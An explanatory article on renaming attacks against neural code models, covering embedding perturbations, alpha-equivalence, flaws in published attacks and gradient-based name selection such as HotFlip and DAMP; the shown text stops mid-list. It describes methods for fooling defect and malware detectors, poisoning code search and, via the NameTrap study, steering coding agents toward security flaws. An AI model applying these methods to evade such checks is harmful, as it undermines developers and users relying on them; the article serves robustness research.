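# Renaming Attacks on Neural Models of Source Code: Embedding Perturbations and Equivariant Encoders

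## What does a code model see when a variable is renamed?

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and predicts something about it, such as whether a function contains a bug or who wrote it. Much of a program's text consists of identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, parameters and functions. A compiler uses these names only to tell things apart, so renaming a variable everywhere it occurs does not change how the program runs, provided the new name does not conflict with an existing one. The renaming can still change a code model's prediction, because the model turns every name into a list of numbers and computes its prediction from those numbers. A renaming attack searches for new names that make the prediction wrong without changing the program's behaviour. The renamed program is an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered to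 make the model err while the correct answer stays the same.

In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) show a short C function that, in their reading, may return a pointer to memory it has already freed. CodeBERT, a code model from 2020, correctly classified it as defective. After they renamed two parameters, `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState`, the model classified the function as sound, although the bug was still there.

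### From text to prediction

A smaller function makes it easier to follow what happens in between. This one comes from *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020), where a model that predicts the names of functions gave it the name `swap` with a probability of 95.47%:

```
void f(int a, int b) {
    int temp = a;
    a = b;
    b = temp;
}
```

(In Java the swap has no effect outside the function, which works on copies of the two integers. The pattern of assignments is what the prediction rests on.)

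A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. If it cuts at every word and symbol, the function becomes 24 tokens, and the variable `a` appears at positions 5, 14 and 16. Nine tokens are names the programmer chose: `f` once, `a` and `b` three times each, and `temp` twice. The other fifteen are types and punctuation, which a renaming attack cannot change.

Next comes the embedding table. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector, the token's embedding, whose entries the model learned in training. The model replaces every token by its row, which gives an input matrix with 24 rows. Real embeddings have some hundreds of entries. With made-up embeddings of two entries each, and with `a` renamed to `argc` (the renaming that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source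 Code Processing Models*, use as their illustration), part of the matrix looks like this:

| Position | Token before | Row before | Token after | Row after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `int` | (0.1, 0.5) | `int` | (0.1, 0.5) |
| 5 | `a` | (0.3, −0.2) | `argc` | (0.9, 0.6) |
| 14 | `a` | (0.3, −0.2) | `argc` | (0.9, 0.6) |
| 15 | `;` | (0.0, 0.1) | `;` | (0.0, 0.1) |
| 16 | `a` | (0.3, −0.2) | `argc` | (0.9, 0.6) |
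| 17 | `=` | (−0.2, 0.3) | `=` | (−0.2, 0.3) |

Three rows each change by the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the other 21 stay the same. The L2 norm, or length, of that vector is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) write the effect of a renaming the same way, as the new embedding minus the old embedding wherever the replaced token occurs in the identifier, and zero everywhere else.

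Real tokenisers often split a name. If the vocabulary lacks `argc` and the tokeniser produces `arg` and `c`, the function grows to 27 tokens and everything after the first occurrence moves to a later position. In many models, the input vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) describes this for its own model. The semicolon at position 15 therefore gets a different vector too, although the semicolon itself is unchanged.

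The encoder adds information about neighbouring tokens to each token's vector, which so far has none. In most recent code models the encoder is a transformer, a stack of layers built around a step called attention. For each row, the layer computes weights that depend on how well that row matches every other row, and mixes the rows in those proportions. After a single layer, the vector for `=` at position 17 contains some share of what stood at positions 5, 14 and 16. A renaming that changed three rows of the input can therefore change the attention weights and all 24 rows of the output.

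A classifier needs one vector for the whole function, which pooling produces. One method takes the mean of all the rows. *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) instead places a special marker token in front of the input and keeps only that token's final vector. The classifier then computes a score for each label, for instance the inner product of the pooled vector with a learned vector for that label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

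Without an encoder and with mean pooling, the renaming shifts the mean by 3 × (0.6, 0.8) / 24 = (0.075, 0.1). Suppose the mean was (0.20, 0.10) and the model has only two labels, `swap` with the vector (4, 1) and `main` with the vector (1, 6). Before the renaming, the scores are 0.9 and 0.8, and the model predicts `swap` with 52% probability. Afterwards, the mean is (0.275, 0.20), the scores are 1.3 and 1.475, and the model predicts `main` with 54% probability.

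These numbers were chosen to put the function close to the boundary. With two labels, a probability of 95.47% corresponds to a lead of about 3 in the scores, and the renaming moved the lead by only 0.275, so an attacker would need a name about eleven times as effective to change that label. Such names exist for real models. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes a sorting function that a model labelled `sort` with 98.54% probability. After one variable was renamed from `array` to `ttypes`, the model labelled the function `contains` with 99.97% probability.

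### Why a name is not a pixel

Researchers studied adversarial examples in image classifiers before they turned to code, and the methods do not carry over directly. An attacker can brighten any pixel slightly and still have an image, but cannot change a name by an arbitrarily small amount. In the example, the point halfway between `a` and `argc` is (0.6, 0.2). The network could compute a prediction from that point, but no program text produces it unless some token has that embedding. Only finitely many points in the embedding space belong to tokens, and fewer still belong to tokens that can occur in a variable name. The semicolon, for instance, has an embedding but cannot occur in a name. An attacker can also change each pixel independently, but must give all three occurrences of `a` the same new name.

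Replacing arbitrary tokens often makes a program invalid. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried a word-replacement attack designed for natural language on a model that classifies C and C++ programs by the exercise they solve. The attack changed the prediction in 92.5% of cases, but only 11.1% of the altered programs were still valid, so it succeeded with a valid program in 10.3% of cases. Their own attack, which only renames identifiers, produced valid programs every time.

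The set of permitted names is finite but too large to try in full. If 50,000 tokens can occur in names, each variable has 2.5 billion possible two-token names. Attacks differ mainly in how they pick candidates. Some use a gradient, which estimates how a small change in the input would change the prediction, and others use different methods.

### Tasks and models

Five tasks recur in this research. In method-name prediction, the model predicts a function's name, such as `swap`, from its body. In defect detection, it decides whether a function contains a bug. In clone detection, it decides whether two code fragments give similar outputs for the same inputs. In authorship attribution, it identifies the programmer who wrote a piece of code. In code search, it ranks snippets by how well they match a query in ordinary language.

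The oldest relevant model, *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein et al., March 2018), represents a function by paths through its abstract syntax tree rather than as a sequence of tokens. The tree's inner nodes are grammatical constructions, its leaves are names, types and constants, and each path connects two leaves. For example, `a = b;` yields a path from `a` up to the assignment and down to `b`. The model looks up a vector for each end and one for the path, combines the three, and averages the results over all paths with learned weights. Renaming a variable leaves every path intact but changes the vectors at its leaves. Each leaf is paired with many others, so renaming a variable that occurs three times changes far more than three of the combined vectors.

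Alon and colleagues also measured how much the model depends on leaf values. Hiding the leaf values and keeping the paths lowered its F1 score (a measure of accuracy, explained below) from 58.4 to 12.3, while hiding the paths and keeping the leaf values lowered it only to 40.6. The test somewhat overstates the role of variable names, because the leaves also include types and constants and because the model was trained with all its inputs present. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that an attacker could substantially affect the model's predictions by renaming variables.

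*code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, August 2018), a successor to code2vec, splits each name into words and adds up the words' vectors, so `ArrayList` becomes the vector for `Array` plus the vector for `List`. It generates a method name word by word instead of choosing from a list of whole names.

CodeBERT (February 2020) is a transformer encoder with 125 million parameters. Feng and colleagues trained it on functions in six programming languages, partly by masking 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them from the rest. This training rewards the model for using any regularity in how programmers name things. GraphCodeBERT (September 2020) adds a data-flow graph, which records where the value of each variable comes from. For the swap function, it links `temp` to `a`, `a` to `b` and `b` to `temp`, and renaming the variables leaves these links intact. However, the names remain in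 the input, and the graph improves code search only slightly. Guo and colleagues report a mean reciprocal rank (the average, over all queries, of one divided by the position of the correct snippet) of 0.713 with the graph and 0.693 without it.

*CodeT5* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2021) combines an encoder with a text-generating decoder and calls the model "identifier-aware". *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023) explains that the model is trained to mark which tokens are identifiers and, in a separate task, to recover the identifiers when all of them are masked.

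For their attack experiments, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, adapted the three transformers to several tasks. Before any attack, the accuracies in per cent were these:

| Task | Test examples | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2,732 | 63.76 | 63.65 | 67.02 |
| Clone detection | 4,000 | 96.97 | 97.36 | 97.84 |
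| Authorship attribution | 132 | 82.57 | 77.27 | 88.63 |

The defect detectors answer a yes-or-no question correctly about two times in three, so they were unreliable before any attack. The authorship test set is so small that one example changes the result by three quarters of a percentage point.

### Attackers and measures

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, such as `contains` for the sorting function. When there are only two possible answers, the two goals are the same. In code search, attackers usually try to move a chosen snippet into the top results for a chosen query.

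Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the victim model, the one they want to mislead. In a white-box attack, they have its parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they have at most its outputs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues assume black-box access and use the probability that the victim assigns to the correct label, which some deployed systems don't reveal. An attacker without that probability can attack a surrogate, a different model whose parameters are available, and hope that the names that mislead the surrogate also mislead the victim. Yefet and colleagues point out that an attacker can make a surrogate by querying the victim and training a model to imitate its answers.

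Yefet and colleagues suggest three people who might use a renaming attack: a malware author who wants a detector to label the program benign, a malicious developer who wants to slip a bug past an automatic checker, and a developer who wants a search engine to favour a particular library. In *Vulnerable Code Search*, Wang and colleagues add that such code could reach a search index through fraudulent repositories, malicious commits or compromised maintainers. A newer motive is to mislead AI agents that write code. In the experiments of *NameTrap* (2026), variable names crafted to steer six coding agents towards security flaws succeeded in 31.1% of cases on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. Researchers also use renaming attacks to test how far a model's accuracy depends on names.

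The main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack. These inputs are normally the ones the model first answered correctly. This choice of denominator matters for weak models. CodeBERT's accuracy on defect detection is 63.76%, or about 1,742 correct answers out of 2,732, so an ASR of 50% would lower its accuracy to about 32%. Yefet and colleagues report the complement, which they call robustness, so a robustness of 6% is an ASR of 94%.

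Method-name prediction needs a measure that gives partial credit, such as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are correct) and recall (the share of words in the true name that the model predicted). If the true name is `countLines`, the prediction `count` has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. The prediction `countBlankLines` has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. F1 ignores word order, so `linesCount` scores 1.

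Another metric for black-box attacks is the query count, the average number of times the attack runs the victim model on each input. Two attacks with the same ASR can have very different query counts, and the one that needs fewer queries is the more serious threat to a model on someone else's server.

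## When does renaming leave a program's behaviour unchanged?

A program with misleading names is an adversarial example only if it still does what the original did. Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if, for every input, they give the same output and have the same effects, such as writing the same files and raising the same errors. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Renaming attacks rely on a narrower relation, alpha-equivalence, which a computer can check.

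The term "alpha-renaming" comes from the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which everything is a function. In the expression λx. x + n, the λ declares the parameter x, so x is a bound name. Nothing in the expression declares n, so n is free and its value has to come from outside. Alpha-renaming consistently replaces a bound name with another that causes no clash, and programs that differ only in this way are alpha-equivalent. Renaming x to y gives λy. y + n, which is the same function. Renaming x to n causes a clash and gives λn. n + n, a different function. If n is 5 outside the expression and the argument is 2, the original returns 7 and the renamed version returns 4.

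We can test two programs for alpha-equivalence by numbering the declarations in order of appearance, replacing every bound name with the number of its declaration, and leaving free names alone. The programs are alpha-equivalent exactly when the results are identical. Here the first two expressions become λ1. 1 + n, while the third becomes λ1. 1 + 1. Alpha-equivalence is narrower than behavioural equivalence because it allows programs to differ only in their bound names. For instance, x + x and 2 * x always agree on whole numbers but are not alpha-equivalent.

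Whether a name is bound or free depends on how much of the program is available. A function's name is free in a file that only calls the function, but bound in the whole program, which contains both the definition and the calls. Much of the trouble with renaming attacks arises because most code models receive only a single function.

### Four conditions

A renaming meets the definition if four things hold:

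- Every occurrence that refers to the chosen declaration changes, and no other occurrence does.
- Variables that were distinct stay distinct.
- Every other name in the program still refers to the declaration it referred to before.
- The new name is legal in the language, which rules out reserved words such as `for`.

When a reference ends up attached to the wrong declaration, programmers speak of capture. It is easy to confuse with shadowing, where a local variable has the same name as a global one and hides it inside the function. *Renaming Global Variables in C Mechanically Proved Correct* (2016) separates the two with a short program:

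```
int x;
int f(int y) { return y + x; }
```

Renaming the global variable `x` to `y` causes capture, because the last expression becomes `y + y` and both occurrences now refer to the parameter. If the function returned `y + 1` instead, the same renaming would only introduce shadowing, and the program would behave as before because the function does not use the global variable.

An attacker can avoid this analysis by choosing a name that occurs nowhere in the code. Such a name cannot merge two variables or capture a reference, at least within the text the attacker has. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) describes an attack that uses this rule. The rule forbids some harmless renamings, but this hardly matters because thousands of other names are available. The rule also does not prevent clashes with names defined elsewhere. For example, the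 C header `complex.h` defines `I` as the imaginary unit, so renaming a variable to `I` breaks any file that includes the header, even if `I` appears nowhere else in that file.

### How renamings go wrong

A Python version of the swap function shows what happens when two variables merge:

```
def swap(a, b):
    temp = a
    a = b
    b = temp
    return a, b
```

`swap(1, 2)` returns `(2, 1)`. Renaming `temp` to `a` turns the first assignment into `a = a` and the last into `b = a`, so the function returns `(2, 2)`. The syntax tree keeps the same shape, with the same four statements in the same order and names at the same leaves, and Python runs the function without an error.

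Other failures come from references that a renaming tool does not recognise as references. Python lets a caller pass an argument by name:

```
def gross(net, rate):
    return net * (1 + rate)

gross(100, rate=0.2)
```

Renaming the parameter `rate` to `r` throughout the function doesn't change its arithmetic, but a call that passes `rate` by name now raises an error, because `gross` no longer has a parameter called `rate`. The call `gross(100, 0.2)` would still work. C and Java match arguments to parameters by position, so the same renaming is harmless there.

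Names can also appear inside strings. If a function sets `rate = 0.2` and then runs `eval("net * rate")`, Python looks up `rate` only when it executes the string. A parser treats the string as a constant, so a renaming based on the syntax tree changes the variable but not the string, and the lookup fails. Renaming can break reflection in the same way, since reflection lets a running program find its own fields or methods by name.

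Renaming a serialised field can break a different program. Suppose a class has a field `email`, and a library saves its objects as JSON using the field names as keys. If someone renames the field to `contact`, the class still compiles and works, but the saved files now use the key `contact`, and any program that looks for `email` finds nothing. Renaming a public function causes a similar problem. If someone renames `parse` to `read` in a library and updates every call in that library, every other project that calls `parse` still breaks.

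Even professional refactoring tools make mistakes when renaming. Oliveira, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Bugs in the Shadows*, applied 1,152 automatic transformations to a Python project with the refactoring library Rope and found 29 bugs, 20 of them in renaming. Rope accepted reserved words as new names, left some calls with the old name, and renamed methods without renaming the versions that override them. In one case it renamed the method `__lt__` to `compare` and updated every written reference, but the program crashed because Python implicitly calls `__lt__` when it evaluates `<` between two such objects.

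The test was harsh because, apart from reserved words, the new names came from the project itself, which makes collisions more likely. Excluding reserved words, 69 of 317 attempted renamings of fields and methods introduced new type errors. Rope's developers replied to one report that the user was responsible for avoiding a clash. An attack that renames code automatically has no user to do this, so it must include its own check for clashes.

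### What the usual checks prove

Researchers use several checks, and a pass means something different for each:

| Check | What a pass proves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged syntax tree | The code parses, and no statement has moved, appeared or disappeared | Merged variables, capture |
| Compilation | The code obeys the compiler's rules on names and types | Capture by a variable of the same type |
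| Scope analysis | Every reference in the analysed code still has its old declaration | Names in strings, serialised fields, callers elsewhere |
| Running tests | The results agree on the inputs tried | Any behaviour the tests do not exercise |

Scope analysis comes closest to the definition. It parses the program into a tree, then determines which declaration each name refers to before and after the change. As *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) points out, this needs only static analysis, whereas preserving behaviour in general also requires an analysis of control and data flow. A pure renaming doesn't change the order of operations, so preserving the bindings is enough if the program never uses its own names as data and the analysis covers every caller. A parser alone can identify `temp` as an identifier, but can't determine which variable it refers to.

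Compilation catches many mistakes, but it is only a necessary condition, as *Formalizing and Automating Fine-Grained Move Refactorings Across Methods* (2026) notes. The paper cites an estimate that 67.2% of bugs in refactoring tools show up as compilation errors or crashes. In one defect it reports, a tool violated the first condition above by renaming the variable `iterator` to `iterator1` and also changing the call `iterator()` to `iterator1()`, although the method and the variable only shared a name.

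Python has no comparable compilation step, so Oliveira and colleagues used a type checker and counted only the errors that appeared after the transformation. They found the `__lt__` bug without running the program, because the checker reported that `<` no longer worked for the class. They acknowledge that the method can raise false alarms and miss real errors.

Tests are the only check in the table that can catch a failed `eval` or a changed JSON key, but only if some test reaches that line. They complement scope analysis well, and Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) used both in *When Names Disappear*, renaming programs with a tool that avoids capture and then running them. Much of the research on attacks cannot run its renamed code, because the standard defect-detection data consists of single C functions from two large projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, which usually won't compile without the rest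 of their project.

### Do published attacks meet the conditions?

Renaming a local variable is the safest and most common option. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, collected 28 publications that use code transformations meant to preserve behaviour. Of these, 25 include variable renaming, eight parameter renaming, eight function renaming and three object field renaming.

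*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALERT, an attack with some of the most careful renaming rules. ALERT renames only variables that the snippet defines and initialises, and only to valid names that have never occurred in the snippet. It also skips variables that share a name with a field, which guards against mistakes like the one that turned `iterator()` into `iterator1()`. The paper's opening example nevertheless renames a parameter, `buffer`. This doesn't affect callers in the example, which is in C, but ALERT also handles Python, where renaming a parameter can break calls that pass it by keyword.

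Yefet and colleagues hold that renaming needs no semantic analysis, and they check that the new name does not collide with an existing variable. This is nearly right for local variables in Java and C#, the languages their attacks target, but it depends on what counts as an existing variable. In the Java method `int add(int n) { return total + n; }`, `total` is a field declared elsewhere in the class. A check that looks only at the method's own declarations would allow `n` to be renamed `total`, and the method would then return twice its argument. A check against every name in the text would prevent this.

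*STRATA* (Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly, 2021), an attack that picks names by the length of their embeddings, carries a larger risk of changing a program's behaviour. It replaces one randomly chosen local variable, but for Python it treats every variable as local, because a function's body does not always reveal which ones are. For example, a function's body might be `return net * RATE`, where `RATE` is a constant defined at the top of the file. If the attack renames `RATE` inside the function, the function fails because the new name has no value. The body alone does not show whether `RATE` is a parameter or a global variable, but the parameter list does. Python treats a name as local if the function takes it as a parameter or assigns to it, unless a `global` or `nonlocal` statement overrides this, so a parser given the whole function could classify nearly every variable correctly. STRATA's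 Python results therefore include an unknown number of programs that no longer work, while its Java results do not have this problem.

Renaming a function safely requires access to the whole program. *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair* (2024) describes a test that renames a method and updates all its calls within the context that the model receives, but calls outside that context keep the old name. The code-search attack of Wang and colleagues renames functions, variables, macros and modules. In their example, it renames the method `write_fits` and its variables, so any caller elsewhere would fail. Renaming a macro or module is safe only if the attacker can also change its definition.

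Wang and colleagues base their claim of equivalence on an unchanged syntax tree and two rules: all occurrences of an identifier get the same new name, and different identifiers get different new names. They then parse the renamed code again. The second rule prevents the merger in the swap example, which the tree comparison would miss. As stated, though, this rule compares the new names only with one another, not with names that stay the same. Their example method contains the line `hdu_data = fits.table_to_hdu(tab)`, where `fits` is a module that the attack does not rename. Renaming `tab` to `fits` would satisfy both rules and leave the tree unchanged, but the line would then look for `table_to_hdu` in a table instead of the module.

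None of these papers counts how many of its renamed programs actually behave differently. In the closest check, Hort and colleagues ran 39 supposedly behaviour-preserving transformations from four published code collections on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, and inspected up to 20 results of each by hand. They rejected 23 of the 39. One faulty result was enough for rejection, so the rejection rate doesn't measure the share of transformed programs that were wrong. Many of the transformations also changed more than names, for instance by moving variable definitions into loops. But one collection's variable renaming was faulty too, because it overlooked assembly code embedded in C functions, which can refer to C variables by name.

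How much such errors matter depends on the purpose of the attack. If a function's callers break but its body computes the same result, a model asked to find a bug in that body should still give the same answer, so the measured success rate is still valid. But an attacker who wants to insert the function unnoticed into a working project has failed, since the build or the first test run would expose the change. Merging two variables is worse because it changes the function itself. If this introduces a bug, a detector that changes its answer from "sound" to "defective" is correct.

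### Meaning for machines and meaning for readers

Everything so far concerns what Yang and colleagues call operational semantics, the meaning a machine uses to compile and execute code. They distinguish it from natural semantics, the meaning that names convey to human readers. The distinction builds on earlier work by Casalnuovo and colleagues, who proposed that code carries information on two channels. *NatGen* (2022) describes a formal channel, which compilers and interpreters use, and a noisier natural channel of variable names and comments, which people use.

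Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a C function, `buffer_empty`, that checks whether its parameter `buffer` has an offset of zero. An older attack fooled the model by renaming `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, and ALERT fooled it by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. All three versions have the same operational semantics. A queue can be empty, so a reader of the `queue` version still gets roughly the right idea, whereas a reader of the `qmp_async_cmd_handler` version would look for a command handler that isn't there. They argue that an attack should preserve both kinds of meaning, partly because of a finding that 21.7% of patches in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects were rejected for bad names or breaches of coding conventions. They test naturalness by having programmers rate it.

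Renaming can preserve a program's operational semantics and still introduce a false name. Le and colleagues deliberately create such cases, for example by giving a function that adds numbers the name `compute_max`. The function still returns the sum because execution doesn't depend on what "max" means, but a reader relies on that meaning and comes away with a wrong belief about the program.

This raises a problem for the definition of an adversarial example, which requires the correct answer to stay the same. For some tasks it clearly does. If the task is to predict a program's output, as in some of Le and colleagues' experiments, the correct answer is whatever the machine returns. In clone detection, Yang and colleagues define a clone as code with equivalent operational semantics, so names don't affect whether code counts as a clone. A function that uses memory after freeing it has a bug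 whatever its variables are called.

Other bugs depend on what the code is meant to do. A function that adds its inputs is correct if it is named `compute_sum`, but a reviewer would be right to report a defect if it were named `compute_max`. If a model's answer changes from correct to buggy after this renaming, the new answer matches the reviewer's. Counting the change as a successful attack assumes that the original name still describes the function's purpose.

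The difficulty is greatest when the label itself belongs to the natural channel, as in method-name prediction:

```
double f(double width, double height) {
    return width * height;
}
```

The obvious name for a function that multiplies its parameters `width` and `height` is `area`. If the parameters are renamed to `price` and `quantity`, the obvious name becomes `totalCost`, and a model that predicts it agrees with how a programmer would read the code. The two versions are alpha-equivalent, so their operational semantics give no reason to prefer either name. Code summarisation and code search have the same problem, since a query for the area of a rectangle fits the first version much better than the second. Neutral names such as `v1` and `v2` avoid the false suggestion, but they also remove the information needed to predict `area`, so a wrong answer shows only that the model cannot recover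 that information.

The dispute fades as the code's structure makes its purpose clearer. In the example from Yefet and colleagues, where one new variable name changed the prediction from `sort` to `contains`, the loops still compare neighbouring elements and swap them, and no programmer would call the renamed function `contains`. Likewise, `write_fits` still passes its data to a library function called `write_hdus`, even if its own variable names suggest loading.

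In authorship attribution, renaming can make the label partly inaccurate, even though it doesn't change who wrote the original program. After the attack, the original programmer is still labelled as the author of the whole text, but someone else has chosen some of the names. This matters because a programmer's choice of names is part of the style the model uses to identify them.

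## How does a gradient choose the new name?

A model's loss measures how far its prediction is from the correct answer. The usual loss for a classifier, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. A gradient attack instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. In the two-label example from the first section, renaming `a` to `argc` lowered the probability of `swap` from 52% to 46%, which raised the loss from 0.644 to 0.784.

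An attacker could find the most damaging name by running the model once for every name in the vocabulary, but using the gradient is faster. For each position i in the input, the gradient is a vector g_i the same length as the embedding at that position. Each entry of g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as the matching entry of the embedding grows. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, produces these vectors for all positions in a single backward pass.

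### The first-order score

If the embedding at position i moves by a small vector δ_i, the loss changes by about δ_i · g_i, where the dot is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add the results). If several embeddings move at once, the estimated changes add up. This first-order approximation treats the loss as if its slope were the same everywhere.

Let P be the set of positions where the old name occurs, e the old name's embedding and e′ the new name's embedding. Every position in P moves by the same vector, e′ − e, so the estimated change in the loss is

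Σ (e′ − e) · g_i = (e′ − e) · Σ g_i,

with both sums running over P. Write G for the summed gradient Σ g_i. The score of a candidate name is then (e′ − e) · G.

The attacker sums the gradients over all occurrences of a variable because they can point in opposite directions. Suppose a variable occurs twice, with gradients (1, 0) and (−3, 0). A new name that moves the embedding by (1, 0) raises the loss by about 1 through the first occurrence and lowers it by about 3 through the second. Both occurrences must get the same name, so the loss falls by about 2 overall. An attacker who looked only at the first gradient would pick this name even though it lowers the loss.

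We can check the formula on the swap function. The model in that example averages all 24 rows without an encoder, so the gradient is the same at every position, about (−0.059, 0.099). Its sum over the three occurrences of `a` is (−0.178, 0.297). The inner product of that sum with the change (0.6, 0.8) gives an estimated loss increase of 0.131, and the actual increase was 0.140. In a model with an encoder, the gradients differ by position and the estimate is usually less accurate, partly because it ignores how the occurrences of a name affect one another through attention.

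The term e · G is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates requires only e′ · G. Each possible e′ is a row of the embedding table, so multiplying the table by G gives all the scores together. For several variables, the attacker makes their summed gradients the columns of a matrix and multiplies the table by that matrix. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li et al., 2019) uses this product to attack translation models and notes that it takes no more computation than scoring the model's output vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens and embeddings of 768 entries, one variable takes about 38 million multiplications, whereas testing the same names directly would take 50,000 runs of the model.

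The method comes from attacks on ordinary text. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to find single-character changes that made a classifier assign news articles to the wrong topic. It represented each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for that character and a 0 for every other symbol in the alphabet. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table picks out one row of the table, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector has the entry e_b · g for each symbol b. Subtracting the entry for the current symbol a gives (e_b − e_a) · g, which is the same score in different notation.

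Whole words were harder to attack in this way, because a new word can change what a sentence means. Ebrahimi and colleagues required, among other things, that the replacement have the same part of speech and a similar embedding. Under these rules, they found adversarial examples with one or two changed words for only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the model had classified correctly. Renaming a variable needs no such rules to preserve what the program does, so an attacker can search nearly the whole vocabulary. Wang and colleagues still used the summed score in their 2026 attack on code search.

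### Why the best score may not be the best name

A two-dimensional example shows where the score can go wrong. Let the summed gradient be G = (0.6, 0.2) and the old name's embedding be (1, 0). The vocabulary has three other names, with embeddings (2, 1), (0, 3) and (5, −2). For (2, 1), the change is (1, 1) and the score is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. For (5, −2), the change is (4, −2) and the score is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0, the highest of the three.

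Another approach, modeled on attacks on images, moves the old name's embedding a fixed distance in the direction of the gradient, then picks the token whose embedding is nearest to the new point. The gradient has length √0.40 ≈ 0.63, so a step of length 1 in its direction is (0.95, 0.32) and moves the embedding from (1, 0) to (1.95, 0.32).

| Candidate | Change from old name | Length of change | First-order score | Distance from (1.95, 0.32) |
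|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| (0, 3) | (−1, 3) | 3.16 | 0.0 | 3.32 |
| (5, −2) | (4, −2) | 4.47 | 2.0 | 3.83 |

The nearest token is (2, 1), while the score favours (5, −2). Expanding the squared distance explains the disagreement. For a step of length s, the nearest token is the one that maximises

(e′ − e) · G / |G| − |e′ − e|² / (2s),

where |·| stands for the L2 norm. This is the first-order score, divided by a constant, minus a penalty for distance. A short step makes the penalty large. In the example, any step shorter than about 0.79 leads back to the old name, so nothing changes. Between 0.79 and 4.7 the choice is (2, 1), and beyond 4.7 the penalty is so weak that (5, −2) wins under both rules.

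Among all points at distance 1 from the old name, (1.95, 0.32) has the highest estimated loss, but no name has that embedding, so neither rule can choose it. The nearest-token rule substitutes the closest real token on the assumption that it has a similar effect, but the vocabulary may be too sparse for that. As *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) points out for ordinary text, the token nearest to the shifted embedding can lie far from the original one. The first-order score avoids this problem by comparing only real tokens, but it assumes that the slope at the old name still holds at those tokens. If the loss curves so that the true gain falls short of the estimate by a tenth of the squared distance from the old name, then (2, 1) raises the loss by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and (5, −2) by 2.0 − 2.0 = 0.

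The score also favours long vectors, because the inner product e′ · G equals the length of e′ times the length of G times the cosine of the angle between them. The candidate (2, 1) points almost exactly along the gradient, with a cosine of 0.99, but its length is only 2.24. The candidate (5, −2) has a cosine of 0.76 and wins because its length is 5.39. Experiments are needed to tell whether names with long embeddings actually mislead models more, and the next section takes up that question.

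Experiments on ordinary text give some support to the linear score despite its flaw. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried both rules when searching for short phrases that mislead a model on any input, and the linear score converged faster. Michel and colleagues allowed only the ten nearest neighbours of the original word as replacements, partly because the first-order assumption is more likely to hold for small changes. In one of their French-to-English models, this restriction reduced the drop in translation quality from 25.6% to 15.2%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the estimate's accuracy, since nearby words also tend to have similar meanings, which makes the altered sentence easier to translate. But it suggests that distant tokens can do a lot of damage even though the estimate is least reliable for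 them.

The practical remedy is to use the score only to draw up a shortlist. Wallace and colleagues take the best-scoring tokens at each position, commonly 20, and run the model to see which changes the loss most. They report that considering several candidates greatly improved their results. To change several tokens, Ebrahimi and colleagues replace them one at a time, recomputing the gradient after each change and keeping a few promising versions as they go.

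When an attack builds a name from several tokens, the tokeniser may split that name differently. For example, the tokens `ar` and `gc` form `argc`, which the tokeniser may split into `arg` and `c`, whose embeddings the attack never considered. Wallace and colleagues therefore turn the chosen tokens back into text and tokenise it again after every replacement. They found that different splits rarely caused problems for phrases of three to six tokens. The problem does not arise in code2vec, which has one embedding for each whole name.

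### DAMP, step by step

Yefet and colleagues brought the method to source code in 2019 with an attack called DAMP, for Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs. The gradient of the loss with respect to a name's index in the vocabulary would be useless, since names number 1041 and 1042 need have nothing in common. DAMP therefore represents the name by a one-hot vector v over all the names the model knows, and proceeds as follows:

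1. Choose one local variable or parameter. The attack renames only this one, to keep the new program close to the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss J with respect to v. In an untargeted attack, J is the loss for the correct label, and the attacker steps uphill: v′ = v + η∇J. In a targeted attack, J is the loss for the label the attacker wants, as if that label were correct, and the attacker steps downhill: v′ = v − η∇J. The number η is the step size.
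3. Take the names with the k largest entries in v′.
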